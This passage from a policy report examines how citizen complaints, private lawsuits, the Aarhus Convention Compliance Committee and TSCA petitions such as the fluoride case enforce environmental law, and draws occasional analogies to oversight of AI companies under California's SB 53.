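Research on complaints comes closer to answering this question. A complaint costs much less than a lawsuit, and the agency decides what to do with it, as California's government does with reports from the public under SB 53. In *Citizen complaints, regulator behavior, and air pollution emissions*, Evans and Shimshack studied more than 50,000 complaints that Texans sent to the state's environmental agency between 2003 and 2013. They combined these with records of emissions, inspections and compliance for every regulated stationary source of air pollution in the state.

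Evans and Shimshack used the weather as an instrument to estimate the effects of complaints. Wind and rain affect whether people notice a smell or a cloud of dust, and so whether they complain, but probably don't directly affect how the agency treats a factory. In a draft they labelled preliminary, they found that complaints led to more inspections and notices of violation at the factory people complained about, but apparently to fewer at other factories. That factory's compliance seemed to improve slightly, probably because of the inspections, but they found no effect on compliance in the county as a whole.

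This is a different kind of crowding out, in which the agency does no less overall but moves its inspectors to wherever people complain. The public may lose if the neglected factories are worse, but inspection results suggest that the agency often gains from the change. Texas Tribune's *Senator's bill would fine Texans for multiple environmental complaints* (2023) reported Evans's later finding that complaint-led investigations were two to four times as likely to find violations as other investigations. This comparison doesn't account for how serious the violations were, however, and a bad smell near a wealthy suburb may be less dangerous than an odourless leak elsewhere.

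That finding comes from a larger study, *Environmental citizen complaints* by Colmer, Evans and Shimshack, which covers more than 130,000 Texas complaints. The study also reports that monitoring rose sharply after people complained. Texas officials therefore appear to take complaints seriously, although the bill the Tribune described would have fined people who repeatedly made complaints that led to no enforcement.

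Evidence from food safety is less encouraging. Wang (2023), in *Essays on Food Safety Economics*, compared federal inspections of American meat and poultry plants before and after the companies were sued by people who said they had been harmed. After a suit, inspectors carried out fewer of the tasks most relevant to the dispute, and Wang found no statistically significant change in the plants' safety practices. The plaintiffs were claiming harm to themselves, so the results may not apply to environmental groups seeking a court order. But they conflict with the idea that litigation always draws inspectors' attention to a problem.

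### When a lawsuit changes the rules

Citizen suits can also influence government in ways that counts of inspections and fines don't capture. A group can ask a judge to apply a law to an activity that the agency has chosen to ignore. If the group wins, the agency or Congress may have to decide what the rule should be. Coplan argues that this happened under the Clean Water Act with shooting ranges, animal waste, pesticides and water transfers. The cases Coplan chose are not a fair sample of citizen suits, since Coplan represented plaintiffs in several of them and sat on the board of Waterkeeper Alliance, a plaintiff in others.

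The act requires a permit to discharge any amount of a pollutant from a pipe, ditch or similar source, which gave groups many possible defendants. In the shooting case, members of the New York Athletic Club had fired at clay targets over Long Island Sound, dropping shot and broken targets into the water. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that the club needed a permit. The EPA later published guidance on managing lead at outdoor ranges, but it does not bind the owners.

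The litigation over animal waste had a larger effect. Neighbours of Southview Farm, a big dairy in New York State, sued because liquid manure from its fields was reaching streams. In 1994 a federal appeals court upheld a jury's verdict against the farm. The EPA tightened its national rules for large livestock farms in 2003, requiring most of them to apply for permits and plan how they spread manure. Two years later the same court struck down the requirement that farms apply even if they discharged nothing. It also let the EPA exempt rainwater runoff from fields where farmers had spread manure properly.

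The government first tried to reverse what the groups had won on pesticides. An Oregon irrigation district had used a herbicide in its canals, and a leak killed more than 92,000 young steelhead trout. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the district needed a permit even though the EPA had approved the product's label. The EPA responded in 2006 with a rule that exempted most pesticide spraying over or near water. Another appeals court struck down the rule in 2009, and in 2011 the EPA issued a general permit, a standard set of conditions that covers many users. The House of Representatives voted that year to remove the permit requirement, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

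The groups that sued over water transfers did worse. New York City was sending muddy water from a reservoir through a tunnel into a trout stream. The groups sued, and in 2001 an appeals court agreed that the city needed a permit. The ruling threatened to affect many other projects that move water between rivers and lakes. The EPA responded in 2008 by exempting most such transfers nationwide, which made similar suits much harder to win. The same court upheld the exemption in 2017.

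Groups had an advantage in these cases because they could present their interpretation of the law to a judge before the EPA issued a formal rule. At the time, courts usually deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. Agencies may now find it harder to undo a group's victory by reinterpreting the statute, though Congress can still change the law.

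A suit over an AI company's safety framework could have equally mixed results. If a court had ruled against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, California might have responded by requiring clearer frameworks or by exempting companies that misread their own wording in good faith.

### Should agencies be able to screen private suits?

Lawyers disagree about whether public and private enforcers should have overlapping powers. *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement*, a Vanderbilt law review article, defends the overlap with an idea from engineering, that a second system can catch what the first one misses. Suppose an agency misses 40% of serious violations and private groups miss 70%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 28% (0.4 × 0.7). If the groups find only violations the agency has already found, 40% are still missed. The article therefore recommends using enforcers who differ from each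 other, but Gardner's evidence suggests that private groups rely heavily on the agency's findings.

The article distinguishes between an agency that misses good cases and one that settles them too cheaply. If the agency misses cases, private people need the power to bring them, but duplicate suits waste money. If it settles too cheaply, a group may need to sue even after the settlement. To avoid punishing the company twice, a court could subtract the first payment from the second. A company that had paid the agency $100,000 and then lost a case worth $300,000 would owe another $200,000. However, companies have less reason to settle with an agency if someone else can reopen the matter.

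In *Public-Private Co-Enforcement Litigation*, Bornstein also emphasises the benefits of overlap and warns that recent restrictions on both public agencies and private plaintiffs put adequate enforcement at risk. If public and private enforcement substitute for each other, restricting one is tolerable as long as the other can expand, but when both are restricted, neither can make up for the loss of the other.

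People who share Mance's concern that private enforcers put private interests first might want an agency to approve each suit. The agency can see the whole caseload, so it could stop trivial suits, protect a useful agreement with a company, and prevent a group from setting a bad precedent with a weak case. But an agency that refuses to enforce a law for political reasons could use the same power to stop anyone else from enforcing it. The federal government's attempt to end the NAACP's suit over xAI's turbines shows that this could happen.

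Adelman and Glicksman (2020) reject the case for strict screening of citizen suits. They conclude that the suits are an important check when a president's ideology conflicts with environmental statutes, and that their findings refute the claim that the suits usurp government authority. An administration with such a conflict is the least suited to decide which suits may proceed.

*The Promise and Perils of Private Enforcement*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, adds the democratic argument that private enforcement is most valuable when it offsets differences in power and lets people use what they know from direct experience. It contrasts suits by workers or consumers against a large company with suits under newer laws such as Texas's 2021 abortion statute, which lets people with no personal injury sue those who help someone get an abortion. Under this test, a school that had used a faulty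 chatbot would have a better claim to enforce an AI law than a stranger looking for a technical violation.

Under a limited form of screening, the agency could object to a suit but would have to give public reasons that a judge could review. The diligent prosecution bar is already harder to abuse than a veto, because the government must do the enforcement itself to block a suit.

### Did private suits increase in 2025 and 2026?

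Lawyers who defend companies report more citizen suits since federal environmental agencies changed their priorities under President Trump, but they have published little data. *Citizen Suits Surge Amid Regulatory Rollbacks*, a client alert from the law firm Frantz Ward that cites court decisions from 2026, describes a renewed wave of suits under the main air, water and waste statutes. It attributes such waves to reduced enforcement, regulatory uncertainty and agencies' lack of resources. It gives no count of suits, and the firm has an interest in telling companies that the risk is growing because it sells legal defence.

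The claim is plausible, and researchers could test it by comparing how many notices of intent the EPA received before and after January 2025. No such comparison appears to be public yet.

Even a large increase in citizen suits would replace only a little government enforcement. At the rates of 2001 to 2016, citizens would have to file about seven times their usual number of Clean Water Act suits against private polluters to make up for a 10% cut in the number of state and federal enforcement actions under the Act.

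## What have complaints under the Aarhus Convention achieved?

Complaints under the Aarhus Convention have led to changes in some national laws and one important EU law. But the changes often took years, and many governments made no recorded progress after losing a case. The 1998 treaty requires its 48 parties, mostly European countries but also the EU, to let the public see environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and challenge those decisions in court. Anyone who thinks a government has failed to do this can complain to the Compliance Committee.

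The Committee can only tell a government that it has broken the treaty and recommend a remedy, whereas a US judge who hears a citizen suit can order a polluter to stop and impose a penalty. The Committee's influence therefore depends on persuasion, publicity and repeated checks.

### How the Committee handles a complaint

The Committee has nine unpaid, independent experts. Governments elect them at the Meeting of the Parties, held every four years, but the experts do not represent their countries. *Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*, a set of slides by its vice-chair, Clément, explains that a state can report itself or another state, and that the treaty's secretariat can refer a case. But members of the public had started 188 of the 195 cases by October 2021, according to official figures cited in Edwards's *Policy Approaches to Compliance with the Aarhus Convention*, a literature review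 for Scotland's environmental watchdog. Nonprofits sent 60% of the public's complaints and individuals about 23%.

The treaty calls such a complaint a communication. The sender does not have to live in the country concerned, prove an injury, hire a lawyer or pay a fee. This makes the procedure much more open than a lawsuit in US federal court, where the plaintiff must show standing.

The Committee first decides whether a complaint is admissible. It rejects complaints that are anonymous, abusive, manifestly unreasonable or outside the treaty's scope. It also considers whether the sender could have solved the problem in a national court, unless that would have been ineffective or unreasonably slow.

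If the Committee accepts the complaint, the government normally has five months to answer. The two sides exchange written arguments and can speak at a hearing. The Committee then sends them draft findings, considers their comments and adopts a final version. If it finds a breach, it usually recommends a change to the country's law or practice.

The findings then go to the Meeting of the Parties for endorsement. Governments cannot appeal them, and endorsement makes them an official interpretation of the treaty, according to the European Commission. The Meeting can declare a country in breach, issue a caution or suspend its special rights under the treaty. It cannot fine a government or cancel a permit. If the government agrees, the Committee can make recommendations immediately, so the country can start work before the next Meeting.

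Lawyers disagree about how binding endorsed findings are. Schneider and Andrusevych (2026), in *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004–2025*, say it is undisputed that they are binding. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg, two legal scholars, argue more cautiously that the findings are not directly binding but, once endorsed, show how the parties agree to interpret the treaty. Their view is easier to defend, since the UK has openly refused to accept some of the Committee's interpretations.

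The Meeting used its strongest sanction against Belarus, which had persecuted environmental activists and closed a group called Ecohome. In 2021 the Meeting voted to suspend the country's special rights from February 2022 unless it reversed the closure. Belarus left the Convention in October 2022, and its citizens lost the right to bring complaints about later events.

### A review of governments, not of companies or risks

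The Committee examines whether a government has respected the public's procedural rights. If a government lets a company build a chemical plant without telling the neighbours, for example, they can complain about the lack of notice, but they cannot ask the Committee to rule that the company was negligent or that the plant is too dangerous.

Complaints under the Convention involve companies only indirectly. Article 9 requires each country to give people a way to challenge private parties that break its environmental law. A complaint under it concerns whether the country provides such a procedure, not whether a particular company broke the law. If California belonged to a similar treaty on AI, The Midas Project could have complained that state law gave it no way to challenge OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, but it could not have obtained a ruling on whether the model was safe.

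The Convention's first article mentions a right to live in an environment adequate to health and well-being. But Edwards notes that when the UK signed the treaty, it declared this right an aspiration and said it was guaranteeing only the rights to information, participation and access to justice.

When the Czech authorities were assessing a plan for two more reactors at the Temelín nuclear power station, a woman in Germany complained that Germans had not had a proper chance to take part (ACCC/C/2012/71). The Committee found that Czech law did not do enough to ensure that people abroad would learn about such projects in time. It did not assess whether the reactors would be safe.

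The Meeting of the Parties endorsed the findings in 2017, three years after the Czech power company cancelled its tender for the reactors. The findings could therefore help only people affected by later projects.

In a similar case about Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in England, the Committee recommended that, when deciding whom to consult, officials consider how far an accident's effects could reach, even if an accident is very unlikely. People can therefore have a right to take part because the possible harm is large, without having to show that it is probable.

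### The case about access to the EU's courts

The Committee's best-known case, ACCC/C/2008/32, led to a change in EU law after almost 13 years. ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, complained in December 2008 that the public could hardly ever challenge EU decisions in EU courts.

The main obstacle was a rule that people can normally challenge an EU decision addressed to someone else only if it is of "direct and individual concern" to them. Since 1963, the Court of Justice has interpreted this to require that the decision affect the person in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. If the European Commission approved a pesticide that harmed bees across Europe, no beekeeper could meet this test, because thousands of others would be in the same position.

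The EU argued that it offered an alternative. Under its 2006 Aarhus Regulation, an environmental group could ask an EU institution for an internal review of its own decision, and could go to court if unhappy with the reply. But groups could use this only against decisions about individual cases, such as the approval of one company's genetically modified maize, and not against general rules, which often have much wider effects.

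In 2011 the Committee concluded that the EU would be in breach if its courts kept to their approach and no other procedure made up for it. But it accepted that the Convention does not require review of what public bodies do in a legislative capacity, so the EU could continue to protect its main laws from challenge. The Committee then waited for the courts to decide pending cases about the 2006 regulation. In 2015 the Court of Justice upheld the regulation's restriction of review to individual decisions, and in March 2017 the Committee found the EU in breach.

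The European Commission wanted the EU to reject the findings, although the EU had supported every earlier finding against other parties. According to the campaign group Transport & Environment, national governments pushed for a compromise in which the EU would merely "take note" of the findings. The group quoted Jeremy Wates, head of the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, as saying that no other party had supported the EU's position.

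The EU's legal argument was that endorsing the findings would compromise the separation between its executive and its courts, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *Environmental democracy under pressure*. This was a reasonable objection to telling judges how to interpret the EU treaties. But it did not apply to amending the EU's own regulation, which would have dealt with much of the problem without instructing the courts.

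The EU was also well placed to resist. The European Commission has calculated that the EU casts 27 of the 48 votes at the Meeting of the Parties. The parties try to decide by consensus, and if that fails they need a three-quarters majority, so the EU can block a decision by itself. *Failing to preach by example* (Berny, 2018) recounts how the parties, meeting in Budva, Montenegro, in September 2017, postponed the decision until 2021.

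The postponement gave the EU's critics a deadline. In 2018 the national governments asked the Commission to study the problem and, if appropriate, propose a solution. The Commission proposed an amendment in 2020, and the EU adopted it in October 2021, less than two weeks before the next Meeting. That Meeting endorsed the findings.

The amended regulation lets groups request a review of general rules as well as individual decisions. It covers any measure that may conflict with environmental law, even if the EU adopted it as part of another policy, such as transport. Since 2023, members of the public have also been able to request a review if they gather at least 4,000 supporters from five EU countries, with at least 250 from each. People whose rights are at stake can apply without that support if the measure affects them more directly than the general public.

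Barritt and Leino-Sandberg cite the amendment as an example of the Committee persuading governments through dialogue. The amendment is probably the Committee's greatest success, although national governments, members of the European Parliament and environmental groups also pressed the Commission. The Committee contributed an authoritative ruling, which the EU could delay acting on but could not easily dismiss.

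A dispute over subsidies followed a similar course. In 2015 two Austrian groups complained (ACCC/C/2015/128) that they had no way to challenge the Commission's approval of British state aid for Hinkley Point C. The Committee found a breach in 2021, and the parties again put off their decision. The Council of the European Union (2025) then settled the EU's position for the November 2025 Meeting. The parties evidently endorsed the findings there, because Schneider and Andrusevych list only one finding as still unendorsed, and it concerns the UK.

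Even with better access to review, groups cannot reopen every policy choice. *EU's Aarhus Regulation cannot be used to challenge indirectly a level of climate ambition* (Ziegler, 2026), a law professor's blog post, reports a case in which two civil society groups disputed the Commission's rules on how much greenhouse gas each EU country may emit, arguing that the targets were too weak. The EU's General Court upheld the Commission's refusal to review the rules because the Commission was only implementing targets that the legislature had set. Groups that dispute a scientific risk assessment must instead raise serious doubts about it.

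### The cost of going to court in the UK

In the UK cases, the government made a substantial change but did not fully comply. The losing side in Britain usually pays the winner's legal costs, so someone who wants to challenge a permit may give up because a defeat could cost them their savings. The Aarhus Convention requires environmental cases to be "not prohibitively expensive".

In one early case, a Northern Irish court ordered a residents' association to pay £39,454 in legal costs after the association lost a challenge over an airport in Belfast. The Committee found this amount prohibitively expensive. In a broader case, ACCC/C/2008/33, ClientEarth and others complained about the system in England and Wales. The Committee concluded in 2010 that the UK relied too much on judges' discretion and had no clear way of keeping costs affordable. The Meeting of the Parties endorsed both findings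 in 2011.

In 2013 the government capped how much of the winner's costs the loser pays in environmental challenges to public decisions in England and Wales. An individual who brings a challenge and loses normally pays no more than £5,000, and an organisation no more than £10,000. If the challenger wins, the public body pays no more than £35,000.

Suppose a local group spends £50,000 on a case and the government spends £60,000. If the group loses, the cap limits what it owes the government to £10,000, instead of up to £60,000. If it wins, it can recover £35,000 of its own costs and must find the other £15,000 elsewhere. The caps make the risk much smaller and more predictable, but winning can still cost a group a lot of money.

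The UK government was also under pressure from the EU when it introduced the caps. The European Commission was suing the UK over the same problem, and the Court of Justice could eventually have imposed fines. The Court ruled against the UK in 2014. It is hard to tell whether the Committee's findings alone would have led to the caps.

The reform also did not cover private nuisance claims, in which people sue a neighbour, such as a landfill operator, over smells or dust that spoil the use of their homes. The barristers' chambers No5 (2026) traces this dispute to two complaints from 2013. The Meetings of 2017 and 2021 both recorded that the UK's costs rules still did not meet the Convention's requirements, and the problem remained unresolved in early 2026.

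The existing protection could become weaker. EconoTimes' *UK Sets 2027 Deadline for Environmental Legal-Cost Rule Changes* (2026) reported in November that the government plans new rules by the end of 2027. A taskforce on nuclear regulation had recommended raising the caps with inflation and doubling them at each stage of a challenge, arguing that low caps encourage hopeless cases that delay construction. For claimants who raise money from the public, it proposed a cap of 70% of the amount raised. A group that raised £100,000 would risk £70,000, seven times the present limit.

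The government has not adopted these proposals, and it says the reforms will respect its international obligations. But the Committee has no power to stop a country from undoing an earlier improvement. Someone would have to raise the problem with the Committee again, and the process could take several more years.

### How often governments comply

The most systematic study of the Committee's influence, *Non-Judicial, Advisory, Yet Impactful* (Samvel, 2020), examined the Committee's rulings on access to justice from 2004 to 2012 and followed the results until June 2019. It found that governments had made no recorded progress in 59% of the cases and some progress in the rest.

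Samvel based these judgements on the Meeting of the Parties' assessments of whether each government had carried out its recommendations, which included changes to legislation, policy and practice. Any degree of compliance counted as progress, so the 41% includes governments that had done only part of what the Committee wanted.

The coding can be generous in other ways. Germany used to let environmental groups challenge certain decisions only if they alleged a breach of a law "serving the environment". The Committee found in ACCC/C/2008/31 that this was too narrow, and Germany changed its legislation. Samvel points out that the Committee accepted the new wording without asking for evidence of how the courts were applying it. The study also puts Germany's non-compliance at only 36 months, because it counts from the Meeting's decision in 2014 rather than from the complaint in 2008.

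On the other hand, the study ended too early to include some successes, such as the EU's amendment of its Aarhus Regulation more than two years after June 2019. The sample is also small, with about 20 findings against 12 parties, so reclassifying one case would move the result by about five percentage points. The figures are good evidence that governments often do little for years, but they are not a reliable estimate of how many eventually comply.

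Samvel argues that whether a government complies typically depends on what the ruling requires and how well that fits conditions in the country, and much less on whether the Committee resembles a court or its rulings are legally binding. This challenges scholars who attribute the Committee's influence to its increasingly court-like character. If Samvel is right, making the rulings formally binding would do little to improve compliance.

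The EU and UK cases fit this explanation fairly well. The EU acted once its national governments wanted a change, and it chose a solution that left the courts' restrictive rule in place. The UK capped costs in challenges to public decisions but not in disputes between private parties, where a cap would shift costs onto companies and landowners. Neither case shows what a binding order would have achieved.

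People who have worked with the Committee tend to judge it more favourably. In *Ten years a chair*, published in the Journal of Environmental Law, former chair Ebbesson (2025) argues that the Committee has promoted compliance through careful reviews and dialogue with both sides. He also believes its findings have a significant legal effect on how countries interpret the Convention, and concludes that it is stronger than he expected in 1998. In *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties*, Bechtel (2025) calls the Committee arguably the most effective body of its kind. Bechtel is a lawyer at ClientEarth, which won the case about the EU's courts.

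These authors have reasons to think well of the Committee, but their view need not conflict with Samvel's figures. A finding against one country can influence officials and judges elsewhere, and a study of whether that country complied would miss this. Edwards notes that British courts try to interpret national law consistently with the country's international obligations, even when Parliament has not made a treaty part of domestic law. No study appears to have measured how often such influence changes the outcome of a case.

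The Committee also sometimes finds that a government has complied with the Convention. Samvel counted 13 such cases about access to justice. This should make the Committee's findings against governments more persuasive to judges and officials who have no stake in the dispute.

Complaints have also led to better protection for the people who make them. The Convention forbids governments from punishing or harassing anyone for using their rights under it. After the Committee received increasingly worrying reports of such treatment, the parties created a Special Rapporteur on Environmental Defenders in 2021. The rapporteur, Michel Forst, can contact governments privately, publicise a case or tell a government to stop the harassment. He can act while someone is still in danger, whereas the Committee is usually too slow to do so.

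### Why cases take so long

The Committee had received 169 communications by June 2019, according to Samvel, and 210 by 17 October 2024, according to Clément. No later total appears to be public. The table shows how long some of the main cases took.

| Case | Complaint | Findings | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK legal costs (C/2008/33) | 2008 | 2010 | 2011 |
| Access to the EU's courts (C/2008/32) | 2008 | 2011 and 2017 | 2021 |
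| Temelín (C/2012/71) | 2012 | 2016 | 2017 |
| EU state aid (C/2015/128) | 2015 | 2021 | 2025 |
| UK consultation on legislation (C/2017/150) | 2017 | 2025 | Postponed |

These are prominent cases, not a random sample, and the Committee deliberately paused the one about the EU's courts. But Ebbesson is mainly concerned that the Committee has too many cases and too few resources to provide the timely review promised in the Convention. A similar procedure that took eight years would be almost useless for a dispute about one AI model, although it could still lead to better rules for later models.

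The Committee's work accumulates because it finishes cases slowly and then has to check whether governments carry out its earlier recommendations. A country that ignores a ruling for ten years can take up far more of the Committee's time than one that complies immediately. A rise in new complaints does not explain the delays, since the Committee received about 11 communications a year from 2004 to mid-2019 but only about eight a year from then to October 2024. Even so, the European Environmental Bureau's *Aarhus Convention* (2026) reported that the Committee had a record number of cases by July 2026.

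The members also have little time together. Clément's slides describe four meetings a year of four days each, plus three or four one-day virtual meetings, or about 20 days in total. The members read and draft documents between meetings, but they are volunteers and depend heavily on the secretariat's staff.

That support has almost disappeared. The parties' work programme for 2026 to 2029 provides for two mid-level posts for compliance and other tasks, and one junior post mainly for compliance. The European Environmental Bureau's *NGO Funding letter* (2026), written shortly before a meeting in June, warned that the mid-level posts had been vacant for years and that the junior employee was about to lose their job. The Committee would then have only part of one person's time. The European Environmental Bureau also said that more than half of the parties had not yet paid their contributions for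 2026.

The governments that the Committee reviews also decide how much money it gets. The Council of the European Union's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025) records that the parties kept contributions voluntary, as the EU and its member states had proposed. At the time, the Convention had only about $20,000 available for 2026. A government can therefore weaken the Committee by paying less, without attacking it openly.

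The 2025 Meeting asked the Committee to find ways to deal with its workload. *A cornucopia of Aarhus news*, a blog post by the barrister Maurici, mentions summary decisions on whether complaints are admissible. These could save time if many complaints are clearly outside the treaty, but they would do little for strong complaints already waiting.

The Committee's chair has also proposed monitoring governments less after a ruling, according to the Council of the European Union's *Thirtieth meeting of the Working Group of the Parties (WGP 30)* (2026). This would free time for new cases, so the Committee might issue more findings. But it might also achieve fewer changes in the law, since in both the EU and UK cases the government made its main changes years after the Committee first criticised it.

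### The dispute at the 2025 Meeting of the Parties

The Committee faced the most serious challenge yet to its authority at the most recent Meeting, held in Geneva in November 2025. A month earlier, it had adopted findings on a complaint about the law that governed Britain's withdrawal from the EU. Day explains in *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance* that the Committee criticised the UK for not ensuring that the public could routinely comment on draft environmental legislation.

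The UK refused to endorse these findings. On the morning the Meeting opened, it also refused to endorse the findings on legal costs. According to Barritt and Leino-Sandberg, it claimed that accepting them would cause "constitutional upheaval". Day reports that the UK had first wanted to postpone the findings against every country until the next Meeting, in 2029.

Accounts differ on the EU's role. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg write that the UK proposed the delay with the EU's support. According to the Council of the European Union's record of the Meeting, the EU and its member states proposed postponing only the findings the Committee had adopted shortly beforehand, and only until a special meeting in 2026. Both accounts may be accurate, since the EU and the UK could have wanted different delays while supporting each other in general terms.

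Both argued that governments had not had enough time to study the findings. The objection had some merit, because a month is a short time to study a ruling that might change how a country prepares its laws. But previous Meetings had followed the same timetable, and the Committee had met every deadline in the parties' own rules. Áine Ryall, the Committee's chair, told the governments that it had done so "at enormous cost". The staff shortage, for which the governments were largely responsible, had probably helped delay the findings.

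After Ryall and another Committee member objected to changing the rules retrospectively, the EU dropped its demand. The parties postponed only the decision on the UK and adopted those on other countries. The UK also reserved its position on any new interpretation of its duties that those other decisions contained. The special meeting does not appear to have taken place by early December 2026. Environmental Law Foundation's *Standoff in Geneva threatens Access to Environmental Justice* warned that action on British legal costs might have to wait until after the 2029 Meeting, more than 20 years after ClientEarth's complaint.

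The parties also argued about who should sit on the Committee. The European Commission had nominated a member of its Legal Service, although the Committee's practice was to exclude people who work for the executive branch of a government or the EU. Langrand (2025) reported in *Near rebellions and underhand tactics at Aarhus Convention* that the chair threatened to resign if the nominee was elected. Norway and Switzerland also objected, and the Commission accepted a compromise candidate.

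The parties then agreed to a suggestion from the EU and its member states to review how the whole compliance procedure works. They are surveying governments and members of the public about their experiences and will hold discussions at later meetings. In June 2026 the EU said it strongly supported an independent and effective Committee. It also backed a British proposal to consider revising Decision I/7, the 2002 decision that created the Committee and gave the public the right to complain to it.

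## Can a court or review body judge whether a risk is acceptable?

Courts can judge whether a risk is acceptable, but this is much easier when a public agency has already set a method for measuring it. Most US citizen suits do not raise the question, since the plaintiff only has to show that a company exceeded a fixed limit. The Aarhus Compliance Committee also avoids it. Four rarer procedures put the risk itself in dispute: petitions under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, suits over dangerous waste, internal review of EU decisions, and California's Proposition 65. They differ mainly in who has to prove what, which can decide a case when the science is uncertain.

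### Petitions under the Toxic Substances Control Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act gives the EPA power to regulate chemicals, and Section 21 lets any person petition the agency to start making a rule about one. The EPA has 90 days to grant or deny the petition and must publish its reasons for a denial. If it denies the petition or misses the deadline, the petitioner has 60 days to sue.

Federal judges usually defer to an agency's scientific judgement, but under section 21 they consider the matter afresh. The petitioner must show that the chemical more likely than not presents an unreasonable risk to health or the environment (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard). A risk to a vulnerable group, such as infants, can be enough. Since 2016 the judge has had to ignore costs and other "nonrisk factors".

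If the petitioner succeeds, the judge must order the EPA to start making a rule. The EPA decides what the rule will say, and its options range from a warning label to a ban. The judge can let the agency postpone the work if it lacks resources and is already dealing with greater risks.

A petitioner who only wants the EPA to require more testing has less to prove. The petitioner must show that the existing information is insufficient for a reasoned evaluation, and that the chemical either may present an unreasonable risk or is produced on a large scale with substantial exposure. An outsider can therefore get an order to produce evidence without first proving that the chemical is dangerous.

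### The fluoride trials

About 200 million Americans drink water with fluoride added to protect their teeth, at a recommended level of 0.7 milligrams per litre (mg/L). In November 2016, Food & Water Watch, two anti-fluoridation groups and several parents petitioned the EPA to ban the practice, arguing that fluoride could harm children's developing brains. The EPA denied the petition in February 2017, and the petitioners sued.

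Judge Edward Chen held a seven-day trial in June 2020 but did not rule. He doubted that the plaintiffs had standing, and he wanted to see a forthcoming review by the National Toxicology Program (NTP), the federal government's experts on toxic substances. The plaintiffs filed a supplementary petition, which the EPA also rejected, and Chen held a second, ten-day trial in early 2024. By then the plaintiffs' standing depended on Jessica Trader, a Food & Water Watch member who had become pregnant after the first trial and had spent money to avoid fluoridated water.

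Chen set out the evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2024). The NTP had examined 72 studies of fluoride and children's IQ. Of the 19 it rated high quality, 18 linked higher exposure to lower IQ, as did 46 of the other 53. But the NTP's conclusion applied only to exposures of about 1.5 mg/L or more, over twice the level in American tap water.

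The EPA mainly objected that nobody had established the dose at which harm begins. Chen accepted that this dose was uncertain but held that the plaintiffs did not have to prove harm at 0.7 mg/L, because the EPA's own method for assessing chemicals requires a safety margin. An assessor divides the hazard level, the dose associated with harm, by the dose people receive. The result should normally be at least 10, because some people are more sensitive than others. If the hazard level is the lowest dose at which studies observed harm, the assessor generally applies a second factor of 10, which raises the required margin to 100.

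Chen repeated the calculation with several hazard levels that the experts had debated. The urine measurements come from pregnant women.

| Hazard level | Typical exposure | Actual margin | Required margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mg/L in drinking water | 0.7 mg/L | 5.7 | 100 |
| 1.536 mg/L in urine | 0.8 mg/L | 1.9 | 10 |
| 0.768 mg/L in urine | 0.8 mg/L | 0.96 | 10 |
| 0.28 mg/L in urine | 0.8 mg/L | 0.35 | 10 |

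Every margin was too small, so uncertainty about the exact hazard level did not affect the answer. Even with a required margin of only 10, the hazard level of 4 mg/L would make 0.4 mg/L the highest safe concentration in water. The EPA objected that urine also contains fluoride from tea, toothpaste and other sources. Chen halved the urine figures to count only the share from tap water, and the margins were still too small.

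He then had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable. He considered how serious the harm was, how many people faced it, how vulnerable they were and how strong the evidence was. About two million pregnant women and 300,000 babies fed only formula were exposed, whereas the EPA had found other chemical risks unreasonable when they affected fewer than 500 people. He did not weigh the benefits to teeth. In September 2024 he ruled for the plaintiffs and ordered the EPA to start making a rule.

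The ruling's estimate of the harm is weaker than its finding about the margin. Chen calculated that a typical pregnant woman's exposure could reduce her child's IQ by 2.9 points. He divided that exposure, 0.8 mg/L of fluoride in urine, by 0.28 mg/L, the level he associated with a loss of one point. But 0.28 is the cautious lower end of a statistical range, so 2.9 points is probably too high. A pooled analysis described in the published NTP review found a loss of 1.63 points for each mg/L of fluoride in urine, which would mean a loss of about 1.3 points at the same exposure (0.8 × 1.63). The two figures come from different sets of studies, so the comparison is rough.

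The American Dental Association (2025) and other organisations urged the EPA to appeal the ruling, writing that the court had misunderstood and misapplied the science. I Like My Teeth, a campaign site that supports fluoridation, objected in *Decision in EPA Case* that the National Academies, which advise the government on science, had warned against using the NTP review to draw conclusions about exposures as low as those from fluoridated water.

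That would be a strong objection if Chen had claimed that tap water lowers children's IQ, but he wrote that he had not found with certainty that fluoridated water was harmful. The harder question is whether a safety margin developed for industrial chemicals suits something that communities add to water for health reasons. Chen saw no reason to hold opponents of fluoridation to a higher standard, and the EPA's own expert had testified that the same standard applied.

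### How the fluoride ruling was lost on appeal

The EPA appealed on legal grounds and did not ask the Ninth Circuit to review the scientific findings, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. One of the agency's arguments, according to Mondaq's *Trump EPA Seeks Reversal of Ruling That Typical Levels of Drinking Water*, was that the member whose standing was at issue had natural fluoride in her water supply, so a rule against adding more would not help her.

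On 21 May 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out Chen's ruling because of how he had run the case. American judges are supposed to decide disputes on the evidence the parties choose to present. Both sides had agreed not to use the NTP review at the first trial, and both later asked Chen to rule on that trial's evidence alone, but he insisted on seeing the review. The appeals court called this "commandeering the case" and told him to rule again using only the first trial's record. The decision appears in Food & Water Watch's *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari* (2026).

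The Ninth Circuit did not say whether Chen was right about fluoride. It also left open whether petitioners under section 21 can generally use evidence that was not in their petition. The decision is not binding precedent.

E&E News' *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA* reported that the new record excludes the final NTP review and the studies published between the two trials. Chen must therefore use evidence from 2020 to decide a question about public health today. He must also reconsider standing, and it is unclear whether he may consider Trader's pregnancy, because it began after the first trial. The plaintiffs asked the Ninth Circuit to clarify this. They also obtained an extension until 18 October to seek Supreme Court review, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *No. 26A179* (2026). There appears to have been no further ruling on the risk by early December.

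Ten years after the petition, the EPA is under no order to act on it. In December 2025 the plaintiffs asked for $9.5 million in legal fees, according to Law360's *Food & Water Watch, Inc. et al v. Environmental Protection Agency*. That is 76 times the Environmental Law Institute's 1984 estimate for an average environmental case, adjusted for inflation. The plaintiffs have since lost the victory on which they based the request.

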